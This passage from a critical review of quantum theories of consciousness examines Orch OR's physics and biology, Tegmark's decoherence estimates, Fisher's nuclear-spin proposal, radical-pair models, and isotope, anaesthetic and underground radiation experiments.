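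This is a good reply to the objection, but the problem arises again one step later. When a collapse leaves a protein in one state and not another, the difference has to change what the neuron does, and to do that it must stand out from thermal noise like any other signal.

The formula also gives only the time of the collapse, not its outcome. In the present version of Penrose's physics, the outcome is random. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that "non-computational new physics" influences it, but they have no equation for this influence, which is the non-computable law that the Gödel argument was supposed to require. They say that nobody has noticed the influence because collapse usually happens when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings, whose randomness hides it. The effect would appear only in well-isolated systems, so it resembles the filter function in Carroll and Parola's scheme,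 which is zero in everything physicists have tested.

In Orch OR, collapse doesn't need an observer. Every collapse, in a rock or in a brain, comes with a brief moment of what Hameroff and Penrose call proto-consciousness. Full experience occurs only when a large, isolated and well-organised superposition collapses.

### Microtubules as quantum computers

Penrose's first book did not identify a part of the brain where this could happen. Hameroff suggested microtubules, which he had been studying for years. They are hollow tubes 25 nanometres across that brace the cell and serve as tracks for motor proteins carrying cargo. The wall of a microtubule usually consists of 13 columns of tubulin, a peanut-shaped protein. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins.

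All kinds of plant and animal cells have microtubules, so supporters have to explain why those in neurons are special. Hameroff and Penrose point out that dividing cells repeatedly take their microtubules apart, whereas neurons can keep theirs indefinitely. The microtubules in a neuron's cell body and dendrites (the branches that receive signals) are also short, point in both directions and form networks, which Hameroff and Penrose think are suitable for learning and processing information.

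Penrose and Hameroff treat each tubulin as a switch with two states. In early versions of Orch OR, these were two shapes of the protein. Laura McKemmish and colleagues objected that repeatedly changing the shapes would take too much energy and produce too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed and called their early descriptions unintentionally misleading. The two states are now directions of a dipole. The dipole could be electric, from a shift in the electrons of ring-shaped amino acids, or magnetic, from electron spin.

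A switch that moved only electrons would hardly affect E_G, because nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus. Hameroff and Penrose argue that when an electron shifts by a nanometre, a nearby carbon nucleus moves by a few femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres), roughly its own width. They estimate the resulting energy as

E_G per nucleus ≈ G m² / a

where m is the mass of a carbon nucleus and a is its radius, 2.5 femtometres. This comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so it would take 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei to reach the energy for a 25-millisecond collapse. Hameroff and Penrose put the requirement at 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. That works out at 20,000 nuclei in each, which is the right order of magnitude for a protein of this size. If a thousandth of the tubulins in each neuron take part, the superposition has to include 20,000 neurons.

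Penrose and Hameroff now favour magnetic dipoles, but they say that the effect of these dipoles on the position of nuclei is "less clear". If flipping a spin doesn't move a nucleus far enough, the superposition has too little displaced mass to collapse in time.

They envisage a cycle that repeats about 40 times a second:

1. Signals arriving at synapses set the states of tubulins in the dendrites and cell body.
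2. The microtubules become isolated from their surroundings. Their tubulins enter a superposition and interact according to the Schrödinger equation, as in a quantum computer.
3. Entanglement spreads the superposition to other neurons until it includes enough mass.
4. The superposition collapses, producing a moment of experience and leaving each tubulin in a definite state.
5. These states influence which neurons fire and how strong their synapses become.

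"Orchestrated" refers to how this process is organised. In their 1990s paper *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, Hameroff and Penrose proposed that proteins attached to the microtubule act as "nodes" that tune its quantum oscillations, somewhat as a finger on a violin string changes which notes it can play. Where these proteins attach would affect which tubulin states are likely after the collapse.

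### From synapse to tubulin and back

The coupling question, how neurons and the proposed process could affect each other, applies to each step of this cycle.

Synapses may be able to influence tubulin through the enzyme CaMKII. When a synapse is active, calcium enters the dendrite and switches on this enzyme, which can attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Hameroff and Penrose note that the spacing of the enzyme's six active parts matches the lattice of tubulins in a microtubule, and they suggest that each enzyme could write six bits of information. But such an enzyme typically needs about a tenth of a second to modify one protein. That seems fast enough for storing a memory, but too slow to supply new tastes and sights every 25 milliseconds.

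The microtubules also have to be isolated enough to stay in a superposition, yet open enough to receive these signals. Hameroff and Penrose propose that the two conditions alternate. How long quantum states could survive in warm tissue is a separate dispute.

The superposition also has to spread to thousands of neurons. Hameroff and Penrose propose that it passes through electrical synapses, where channels join the interiors of two cells. These synapses help neurons fire in rhythm, but ions flowing between cells don't automatically entangle the cells' microtubules, let alone shield them from their surroundings. Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 review of the theory's predictions lists quantum tunnelling across these synapses as untested.

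The weakest step is the last one, from tubulin back to firing. After a collapse, a tubulin's dipole points one way or the other. To affect firing, the dipole's direction must change something at the membrane, where the ion channels are. The salty water inside a cell screens out electric fields within about a nanometre, so a dipole could not directly influence a channel much farther away than that. Some chain of molecules would have to carry the signal, and Hameroff and Penrose don't specify one that is fast enough.

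They do mention motor proteins, which might deliver different cargo to a synapse depending on the state of the microtubule they travel along. A fast motor protein travels about a micrometre a second, so in 25 milliseconds it covers 25 nanometres, the width of a single microtubule. The trip from the cell body to a distant synapse takes minutes. Through motor proteins, collapses could in principle influence what someone learns, but not whether they say "bitter" while the coffee is still in their mouth.

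Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings by Björn Naundorf and colleagues as direct evidence that something inside neurons affects firing. In living animals, the voltage at which a cortical neuron fires varies more from spike to spike than the standard Hodgkin–Huxley model seemed to allow. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that an unknown "x-factor", perhaps related to consciousness, adjusts this threshold.

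In 2007 David McCormick and colleagues gave a more ordinary explanation. Spikes begin in the output fibre and spread back to the cell body, where the electrode was. A standard model that includes this backward spread produces similar variation at the electrode. Even without that explanation, a variable threshold would show only that something was affecting the neuron. Supporters of Orch OR would still need to show that the threshold changed with the state of the microtubules.

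*Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) finds a "significant conceptual gap" between these events in microtubules and perception, thought or self-awareness. If the two were linked, though, Orch OR would explain people's reports of experience better than views on which experience has no effects, because what people say would depend on the collapses that produce their experience.

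### Changing the timing

Hameroff and Penrose have also proposed a version in which superpositions need to last only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. If two quantum vibrations have slightly different frequencies, they produce a much slower beat, like two violins slightly out of tune. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, for example, would produce a beat of 40 cycles a second. Conscious moments would follow the beat, and the quantum states wouldn't have to survive for a whole cycle.

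The shorter lifetime requires a larger superposition. Applying their formula, and assuming that E_G grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, gives:

| Lifetime of the superposition | E_G | Tubulins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ J | 10⁹ |
| 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10⁻³³ J | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 10⁻²⁶ J | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

If a thousandth of the tubulins in each neuron took part, as before, the last row would require 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons, or half the neurons in the brain. Hameroff and Penrose suggest a billion neurons, or 1% of the total, which would require at least 5% of the tubulins in each to take part. Either way, the change makes it easier for the superposition to last but harder for it to spread.

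Another timing problem is whether conscious experience comes early enough to control action. Brain activity that goes with conscious perception often appears several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, by which time a tennis player has already returned the ball. Many researchers conclude that experience comes too late to guide such actions. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that quantum effects can act backwards in time, so that a conscious moment influences neurons that fired slightly earlier. They accept that entanglement cannot by itself send ordinary information into the past. But a neuron that fired differently because of a later experience would seem to have received ordinary information from the future.

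### Grush and Churchland's criticisms

Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland's 1995 article attacked both the Gödel argument and the biology. According to Hameroff and Penrose, one of its objections was that microtubules can't be essential to consciousness, because patients remain conscious when they take colchicine, a gout drug that stops microtubules from reassembling.

In their reply, Penrose answered the logical points, largely by referring to his earlier discussion of them in *Shadows of the Mind*, and Hameroff answered the biological ones. He explained that colchicine doesn't cross from the blood into the brain, and that neurons don't keep taking their microtubules apart. When researchers infused the drug directly into animals' brains, the animals became severely impaired and apparently lost consciousness.

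This refutes the argument from gout patients. But the animal experiments aren't evidence for quantum computing either. Everyone agrees that neurons need microtubules, because a neuron that can't transport materials along them will soon stop working properly.

A dispute about the structure of microtubules has ended less clearly. Orch OR works best if tubulins are arranged in a pattern called the A-lattice, but critics point out that microtubules from mouse brains mostly have a B-lattice. Hameroff and Penrose reply that these microtubules contain patches of A-lattice, and that the theory may need it only in a few places or for short periods. That is possible, but it replaces a prediction about ordinary brain tissue with one that is very hard to check.

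Churchland applauded the boldness of the proposal in 1996 but, after looking at the details, put her hopes in cognitive neuroscience. In *More neural than thou (reply to churchland)*, Hameroff later accused her of "neuralism", the belief that networks of neurons will completely explain experience. He is right that nobody has such an explanation yet, but that doesn't answer her complaint that quantum states in microtubules don't explain memory, hallucinations or attention.

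### Testing gravity-related collapse underground

The physics of Orch OR is easier to test than the biology. Diósi and Penrose share a formula for the lifetime of a superposition, so physicists often refer to a single "Diósi–Penrose model", but the two men disagree about how the collapse happens. Diósi has equations in which random noise constantly jostles all matter and gradually turns superpositions into single outcomes. Electric charges give off radiation when jostled, so on his account everything should emit a very faint glow. Penrose thinks collapse is instantaneous, and he has no equations for it.

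The strength of the radiation depends on how widely the theory spreads each particle's mass. If particles were exact points, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly, so physicists spread each particle's mass over a small width, R₀. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. Penrose sets R₀ to the spread that quantum theory gives for the positions of the nuclei in the material, so it is not adjustable.

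Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1.4 kilometres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. They surrounded a germanium detector about the size of a mug with copper and lead and recorded for about 62 days. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, explain the result. The detector registered 576 events in the relevant range of energies, and known sources of radiation should have produced 506. They don't regard the difference as a compelling sign of collapse. The number of events due to collapse should be

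1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ / R₀³

with R₀ in metres. Penrose's prescription gives an R₀ of 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for the germanium crystal, and so predicts about 140,000 events. The data require R₀ to be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times larger. This clearly excludes the combination of Diósi's equations with Penrose's value of R₀.

Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, including Diósi, worked out what the new limit means for the brain in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation* (2022). A larger R₀ lowers E_G, so more tubulins must take part for collapse to happen within 25 milliseconds. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports that if the nuclei move only by about their own width, as Hameroff and Penrose prefer, the superposition needs around 10²³ tubulins, while the whole brain has about 10²⁰.

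If entire tubulins were in two places about 3 nanometres apart, 10¹² of them would be enough. The brain has plenty, but they would all have to share one quantum state for 25 milliseconds, far beyond anything physicists have achieved with large molecules or small mechanical devices. Derakhshani and colleagues assumed that the simplest version of gravity-related collapse is correct, and judged Orch OR "highly implausible" in every case they analysed.

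In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen (2023) accepts the calculation but says nobody had ever advocated the version it refutes. Hameroff and Penrose use the formula for a superposition's lifetime without Diósi's noise. Penrose avoids the radiation by making collapse retroactive. When a particle's superposition collapses to one place, it becomes true that the particle had been near that place all along, so no sudden jump accelerates it and it doesn't radiate.

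McQueen calls this proposal "mind-bending" and notes that it lacks exact mathematical details. He thinks it is reasonable for Penrose to wait for better concepts, because the theories with exact equations have their own problems. Still, Orch OR survives the Gran Sasso result partly because its account of collapse is too incomplete to predict any radiation.

McQueen also suggested that Orch OR could fall back on other collapse theories, such as continuous spontaneous localization, in which the strength and range of the noise are adjustable. That option has since become less attractive. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, used a dark matter detector containing several tonnes of liquid xenon to search for the radiation that collapse should produce. They excluded values of strength and range that physicists originally proposed for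 the theory, at least in its standard form, in which the noise is equally strong at all frequencies.

For Diósi's theory, Aprile and colleagues raised the minimum R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, more than eight times the Gran Sasso limit. A superposition of slightly displaced nuclei would therefore need even more tubulins than Derakhshani and colleagues calculated. R₀ also has an upper limit, because if it were too large, collapse would be too slow to explain why nobody sees everyday objects in two places at once. For an object about 10 micrometres across, they put that limit at roughly 10⁻⁷ metres.

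Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, conclude that these experiments tested the radiation that Diósi's equations predict, not the lifetime formula itself. Noise that was weaker at high frequencies might produce less radiation, but anyone who proposes such noise has to specify it and compare it with other experiments. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a model in which gravity causes collapse without any universal noise, so the limits on radiation don't apply to it.

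A direct test would put a small object in a superposition and see whether it collapsed at the predicted time. Penrose and others have proposed doing this with a tiny mirror. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the effect should begin to show if a crystal 10 micrometres across could stay in two places, about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, for some seconds or minutes. It is still too difficult to keep the surroundings from disturbing such an object.

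If the superposition lasted much longer than the formula allows, Orch OR would lose its physical basis. If it collapsed when the formula predicts, Penrose would have made a major discovery in physics, but we still wouldn't know whether anything similar happens in neurons. Hameroff accepts that biological evidence could refute the theory independently of the physics. *Orch OR*, on Stuart Hameroff's website, states that a failure to find quantum effects in microtubules would effectively falsify the theory, as would finding that anaesthetics don't dampen those effects.

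## Can quantum effects last long enough in the brain to matter?

Orch OR needs superpositions to survive in warm, salty water, where molecules collide constantly. Other quantum theories of the brain require less. Some rely on the spins of atomic nuclei, which heat hardly disturbs. Others rely on pairs of electrons that have to stay in a quantum state for only about a microsecond.

Experiments testing these theories could provide evidence that a quantum effect exists in living tissue, that it changes what neurons do, or that it has something to do with consciousness. Supporters often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

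### Tegmark's calculation

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how fast two kinds of superposition would decohere in a brain.

One superposition Tegmark considers is a neuron that is both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. Tegmark estimates that about a million cross the membrane of a mostly insulated output fibre 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres thick. In the superposition, each of these ions is both inside and outside the cell, in two places about 10 nanometres apart.

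Anything that interacts differently with an ion in the two places becomes entangled with it, and a single water molecule is enough. At body temperature, the molecule's quantum wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres, so the way it bounces off the ion could easily reveal which side of the membrane the ion was on. One collision with any of the million ions therefore ends the interference, and the superposition lasts about

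τ ≈ 1 / (N × Λ) ≈ 1 / (10⁶ × 10¹⁴ per second) = 10⁻²⁰ seconds

where N is the number of ions and Λ is how often each of them collides with something.

The other superposition is in a microtubule. Some physicists had suggested that kinks, places where the tube's electric polarisation reverses, travel along microtubules. Tegmark supposed that a kink with a charge of about 940 electrons was in two places at once, separated by more than the microtubule's width of 24 nanometres. He ignored collisions with water and counted only the electric force from the nearest ion outside the tube.

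| Superposition | What disturbs it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with ions | 10⁻²⁰ seconds |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with water | 10⁻²⁰ seconds |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Electric force from nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| Kink in a microtubule | Electric force from the nearest ion | 10⁻¹³ seconds |

Whether these times are too short depends on how fast the brain works. A neuron takes up to a millisecond to fire, and speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second. If interference between two alternatives disappears before either has time to change, it can't influence what happens next. The neuron then behaves as if it were in one state or the other, with ordinary probabilities. Even a kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, five million times as long as its superposition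 would last.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the details of the neuron. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last just 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Tegmark suspects some people expect longer times because they confuse decoherence with loss of energy. One collision is enough to reveal a heavy object's position and so cause decoherence, though it takes many to slow the object down.

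He also argues more broadly that if different patterns of firing correspond to different experiences, a long-lived quantum process elsewhere in the brain would decohere as soon as it influenced neurons to produce an experience. This is a serious problem for Pearce, who thinks an experience is itself a superposition of neurons. It matters less if the quantum process finishes before it affects neurons, just as a quantum computer can finish a calculation before someone reads the answer and destroys its superpositions.

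Henry Stapp thinks that conscious choices influence the brain through quantum measurement. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), he replied that his theory assumes strong decoherence, so Tegmark's numbers don't count against it.

### Hameroff's reply

In 2002 Hameroff and two colleagues published a recalculation. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree that superpositions of firing and non-firing neurons are unlikely, and they say that no current quantum theory needs them. But they object that Tegmark's travelling kink is not part of Orch OR either, and they make three changes to his microtubule calculation:

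- In Orch OR, atomic nuclei move by only a few femtometres, so they reduce the distance between the two alternatives about ten million times.
- Ions in the cell screen electric charges within about a nanometre, so they replace the kink's charge with the electric dipole of a tubulin.
- Water and protein weaken electric forces, and they assume a tenfold reduction.

Their formula is

τ ≈ 4πε₀ · ε · a⁴ · √(mkT) / (3qps)

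where a is the distance to the nearest ion (14 nanometres), m and q are its mass and charge, p is the dipole of the tubulin, s is the distance between the alternatives, and ε is the factor of ten. ε₀ is the standard constant for electric forces. This gives between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

To reach the 25 milliseconds that Orch OR needs, they assume that a gel of actin, another structural protein, surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the water around them. If this keeps disturbances hundreds of nanometres away, the quantum state would last between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. They also suggest that energy from the cell's metabolism could maintain the state, as the energy supplied to a laser keeps its light coherent.

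Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark calculated the lifetime of a superposition that Orch OR doesn't propose. But their longer estimate comes mostly from assuming a smaller separation. With Tegmark's separation, their formula would give only about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Separating nuclei by only femtometres also slows gravity-related collapse so much that, under the Gran Sasso limits, the brain would have too few tubulins to compensate.

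The formula also uses the dipole of only one tubulin, although Orch OR requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a single superposition. If the two alternatives differ in the state of every tubulin, a disturbance to any one of them can reveal the state of all of them. In this type of calculation, N independently disturbed tubulins shorten the superposition's lifetime by a factor of √N, here about 140,000. The unshielded superposition would then last less than a nanosecond, and the shielded one less than a microsecond.

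The newer version of Orch OR comes closer. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) puts the time it needs at 10⁻⁷ seconds. But by Penrose's formula, collapse in that time requires about 5 × 10¹⁵ tubulins, and even with the best shielding, they would stay in superposition for at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ seconds. Supporters could reply that the disturbances aren't independent, or that microtubules correct errors. Hagan and colleagues suggest that helical paths around the tube might allow error correction, but they don't show that tubulins carry it out.

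They also argue that Tegmark's formula must be wrong because it implies that superpositions decohere faster as the temperature falls, although physicists cool quantum devices to protect superpositions. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) replies that this objection is mistaken about temperature. Tegmark's formula describes ions moving in liquid water at body temperature, so there is no reason to expect it to hold near absolute zero.

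### Nuclear spins in phosphate clusters

In *Quantum Cognition*, the physicist Matthew Fisher (2015) avoided the problem by looking for something in the brain that its surroundings barely disturb. He chose the nuclei of phosphorus atoms.

Many nuclei have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that electric fields can disturb a nucleus's spin if it is greater than ½, but that a phosphorus nucleus, whose spin is ½, responds only to magnetic fields. The constantly fluctuating electric fields in a cell therefore hardly affect it.

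Fisher proposes that these spins influence neurons as follows:

1. When cells break down ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, one of the products is pyrophosphate, which contains two linked phosphates.
2. An enzyme splits the pyrophosphate. Fisher thinks this works only if the two phosphorus spins are in a singlet state, in which they are entangled and always point in opposite directions. The two separate phosphates therefore start out entangled.
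3. Six phosphates and nine calcium ions join to form a cluster called a Posner molecule, which protects the spins. If entangled phosphates end up in different clusters, the clusters are entangled too.
4. Neurons take in these clusters at synapses.
5. Two clusters in a neuron may bind to each other, with a probability that depends on their spins.
6. The bound clusters then fall apart and release calcium. This triggers the release of transmitter, making the next neuron more likely to fire.

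Step 5 turns a quantum state into a chemical event. According to *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025), this happens because the nuclear spins limit how a cluster can rotate, and its rotation affects whether it binds.

Step 6 answers the coupling question much better than anything in Orch OR, because calcium is the normal trigger for transmitter release. Turning a phosphorus nucleus around in the Earth's magnetic field changes its energy by only a few trillionths of an electronvolt, but the spins don't have to trigger release directly. The calcium ions do that once the clusters break up.

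How neurons would affect the spins is less clear. The enzyme produces every pair of phosphates in the same spin state, so that state contains no information about whether someone is tasting coffee or tea. Neurons would have to convey that information by affecting which clusters form or where they go.

*Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) argues that Fisher's process might change the rates of some reactions in an otherwise classical brain, but would hardly amount to quantum computing. Entangled clusters in different neurons could make those neurons release transmitter at the same time, but neurons also do this when they receive the same signals through ordinary synapses.

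Researchers also don't know whether Posner molecules exist in neurons and protect their spins for long enough. Ma and Wang review conflicting calculations. Some find that an ideal, symmetrical cluster would protect the spins well, while others find that real clusters are less symmetrical or that cells would form different clusters. Fisher's theory needs entanglement to last for seconds. In 2018 Thomas Player and Peter Hore included the magnetic forces between nuclei within a cluster and concluded that entanglement would fade far sooner. Nobody has observed entangled nuclear spins in a Posner molecule, in a test tube or in an animal.

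### Calcium and lithium isotopes

Isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry, but their nuclei differ and sometimes have different spins. If brains use nuclear spins, swapping one isotope for another could change what brains do.

In 2020 Chen and colleagues tested this in anaesthetised mice. When they injected a calcium-removing substance into a fluid-filled cavity of the brain, the anaesthesia deepened. Adding calcium reversed the effect, and calcium-43, which has a nuclear spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none. Ma and Wang think this undermines Fisher's theory, because a calcium nucleus with spin inside a Posner molecule should disturb the phosphorus spins around it. The result is less decisive if little of the injected calcium ended up in Posner molecules, or if the molecules do not affect the depth of anaesthesia.

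Lithium looks more promising at first. It treats bipolar disorder, and its two stable isotopes have different spins. Aaron Ettenberg, Fisher and colleagues (2020) used ketamine to make animals hyperactive, as a model of mania, and reported that lithium-6 and lithium-7 affected the animals' behaviour differently.

This may be evidence that the two isotopes affect the brain differently, but it isn't evidence of entanglement. Lithium-7 is also about 17% heavier than lithium-6, so the difference in mass could be responsible. In a 2023 test-tube experiment, the isotopes had slightly different effects on how calcium phosphate forms, which the researchers attributed to differences in the atoms' lowest vibrational energy, which depends on mass. Even if spin explained the change in behaviour, animals that move around less aren't necessarily having different experiences.

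### How radical pairs work

A radical is a molecule with an unpaired electron. Electrons have spin too, and two radicals that form together can make a chemical reaction sensitive to very weak magnetic fields. Zadeh-Haghighi, Siguenza and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Field-dependent Isotope Effect Supports Radical Pair Mechanism in Tubulin Polymerization*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

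1. A reaction produces two radicals, each with one unpaired electron.
2. The two electron spins start out in a singlet state, pointing in opposite directions, or in a triplet state, with a combined spin of one.
3. Nearby nuclei and any outside magnetic field make the two spins turn at different rates, so the pair switches back and forth between singlet and triplet.
4. The radicals react while this is happening. Singlet pairs and triplet pairs react at different rates, and triplet pairs may form different products.
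5. A change in the field, or in the spin of a nucleus, therefore changes how much of each product forms.

A magnetic field of 3 millitesla, about 60 times the Earth's, changes an electron's spin energy by only a third of a millionth of an electronvolt, roughly 1/80,000 of the typical thermal energy. The field can still change the reaction without overcoming thermal energy, because it only has to change the timing of the switching before the radicals react. An electron spin turns once in about 12 nanoseconds in that field, and once in about 0.7 microseconds in the Earth's.

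The quantum state therefore has to last only about a microsecond, which is much shorter than the milliseconds of neural activity. By the time a neuron responds, the result is an ordinary difference in the amounts of chemicals. To affect firing, one of those chemicals would have to change, for example, an ion channel or transmitter release.

### Xenon in mice

The most striking isotope experiment used xenon, a gas that anaesthetises people and animals although it hardly reacts chemically. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li, Lu and colleagues divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each a different isotope. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so they added 0.5% isoflurane, a stronger one. They then turned the mice on their backs and found the concentration of xenon at which half failed to right themselves.

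| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% |

The isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent than those without it. Mass doesn't explain the pattern, because the isotopes' masses differ by at most a few per cent, and xenon-131, which has spin, is closer in mass to the spinless xenon-132 than to xenon-129, which also has spin. Li and colleagues suggest that nuclei with spin take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract the anaesthetic.

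However, these numbers are less certain than they look. If the margins are standard errors, the difference between isotopes with and without spin is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Li and colleagues also calculated the doses that would be needed without isoflurane, which range from 70 ± 4% to 105 ± 7%. The higher dose is impossible at normal pressure, since a mouse can't breathe more than 100% xenon. They multiplied the doses by more than four but left the margins unchanged, so the results appear much more precise than the measurements behind them.

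In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (2021), Smith, Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues reproduced the calculated potencies with a radical-pair model. Xenon is thought to work mainly by blocking NMDA receptors, channels that help neurons excite one another. In the model, a radical pair forms where xenon binds, and the spin of the xenon nucleus changes the products of the pair's reaction. Experiments on fruit flies provide some indirect support. *Magnetic field effects in biology* describes how Luca Turin and colleagues detected signals from electron spins while xenon anaesthetised the flies.

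Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, point out that nobody has found a radical pair at this site. Light is thought to produce the radicals in birds' magnetic sense, but the brain is dark. They also argue that thermal noise would destroy large-scale entanglement too fast, but the radical-pair mechanism only needs quantum effects to last about a microsecond in two electrons. Finally, they object that no known pathway leads from a change in the reaction's products to suppression of the whole brain. This is a problem if the products act on consciousness directly, but less of one if they only change how well xenon blocks its receptor.

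Wang and Ozturk's own explanation relies on the fact that most biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Such molecules can let electrons with one spin direction through more easily than electrons with the other. Wang and Ozturk suggest that they also filter xenon nuclei by spin, so that the isotopes reach the drug's target in different amounts. This model also reproduces the mouse results, so those few numbers are little help in distinguishing the theories. A simple test would be to see whether the isotopes dissolve equally well in oil.

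If Wang and Ozturk are right, nuclear spin affects how a drug reaches its target, and neurons respond to the drug as usual. That would be an interesting quantum effect on the brain, but it wouldn't mean that quantum states produce experience. They acknowledge that their explanation depends on whether the mouse result can be reproduced. Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) are more sympathetic to quantum theories, but in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* they also treat the result as awaiting confirmation.

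### Magnesium and microtubules

Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues looked for the same kind of spin effect in a test tube. Tubulin needs magnesium to assemble normally into microtubules, so they let it assemble with magnesium-25 (which has a nuclear spin), magnesium-26 (which has none), or ordinary magnesium (which is about 90% spinless). They ran each test with and without a 3-millitesla field and measured how much light the solution blocked, which shows how much tubulin has assembled.

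The field significantly increased assembly with magnesium-25 (p < 10⁻⁷) but made no significant difference with the other two. Mass can't easily explain this, since magnesium-25's mass is between those of the two main spinless isotopes. Variations in temperature didn't explain it either.

This is better evidence for a spin-dependent reaction than the xenon experiment, because the effect depends on both the isotope and the field. It still needs independent replication. Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues fitted their radical-pair model to the results without identifying the radicals, but they predict that assembly will fall again in fields above 5 millitesla.

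The experiment contained no neurons. Ordinary magnesium, the kind found in brains, showed no significant effect even in a magnetic field 60 times the Earth's. If spins do change how fast microtubules assemble, this could affect the structure of cells without involving superpositions of tubulin, let alone consciousness.

### Anaesthetics and microtubule drugs

Hameroff thinks that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules. If so, a drug that acts on microtubules might change how well anaesthetics work. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this with a cancer drug that reaches the brain and stabilises microtubules (*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, 2024).

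They exposed eight male rats to 4% isoflurane several times before and after an injection of the drug, and timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex. The people timing them didn't know which injections contained the drug. After receiving it, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight were slower.

The main weakness is that every rat had its control sessions first, so the delay could be due to growing tolerance of isoflurane. Four rats that never received the drug also became 69 seconds slower over about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that tolerance could explain 40 seconds of the delay in the drugged rats, and they conclude that the drug caused the rest. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the delay shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds, and tolerance could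 explain almost all of that. A group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have helped to show whether the drug or tolerance caused the delay.

A larger experiment in mice gave mixed results. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), Li, You and colleagues gave 12 mice epothilone D, a close relative of the rats' drug, and 12 others salt water. The mice given the drug needed less isoflurane, not more. Half of them lost the righting reflex at a concentration of 0.75%, compared with 0.97% for the others. Paclitaxel, which also stabilises microtubules, raised this concentration slightly, from 0.98% to 1.05%. Neither drug significantly changed how quickly the mice lost the reflex, which is what Khan and colleagues had measured.

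In *Conscious active inference II*, Michael Wiest, who led the rat experiment, writes that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. That is fair if any interaction counts, but the study didn't confirm that stabilising microtubules makes animals harder to anaesthetise.

Even a reliable effect would have ordinary explanations. Neurons depend on microtubules for transport, so a drug that alters them could change how neurons communicate. Isoflurane also acts on other proteins. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice became more resistant to the anaesthetic when one amino acid in a calcium channel was changed so that isoflurane no longer activated it. Changing a protein shows more directly that a drug acts on it than adding a second drug with many effects does. These experiments all concern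 how isoflurane works in neurons, and none measured a quantum state.

### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

The evidence for quantum effects is better in isolated microtubules. Their protein, tubulin, contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and then emits light. When many molecules share the absorbed energy in a single quantum state, they can emit it together, faster than they would separately, an effect called superradiance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues predicted superradiance in large networks of tryptophan. As expected, they measured stronger light emission at room temperature from assembled microtubules than from unassembled tubulin.

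In an earlier experiment, Aarat Kalra and colleagues tracked how energy from ultraviolet light moves between tryptophans. In microtubules, the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the distance fell to 5.8 nanometres with isoflurane and 5.6 with etomidate, another anaesthetic. Ma and Wang say the movement is hard to explain if the energy simply hops from one molecule to the next. Khan and colleagues think such results confirm Orch OR's predictions.

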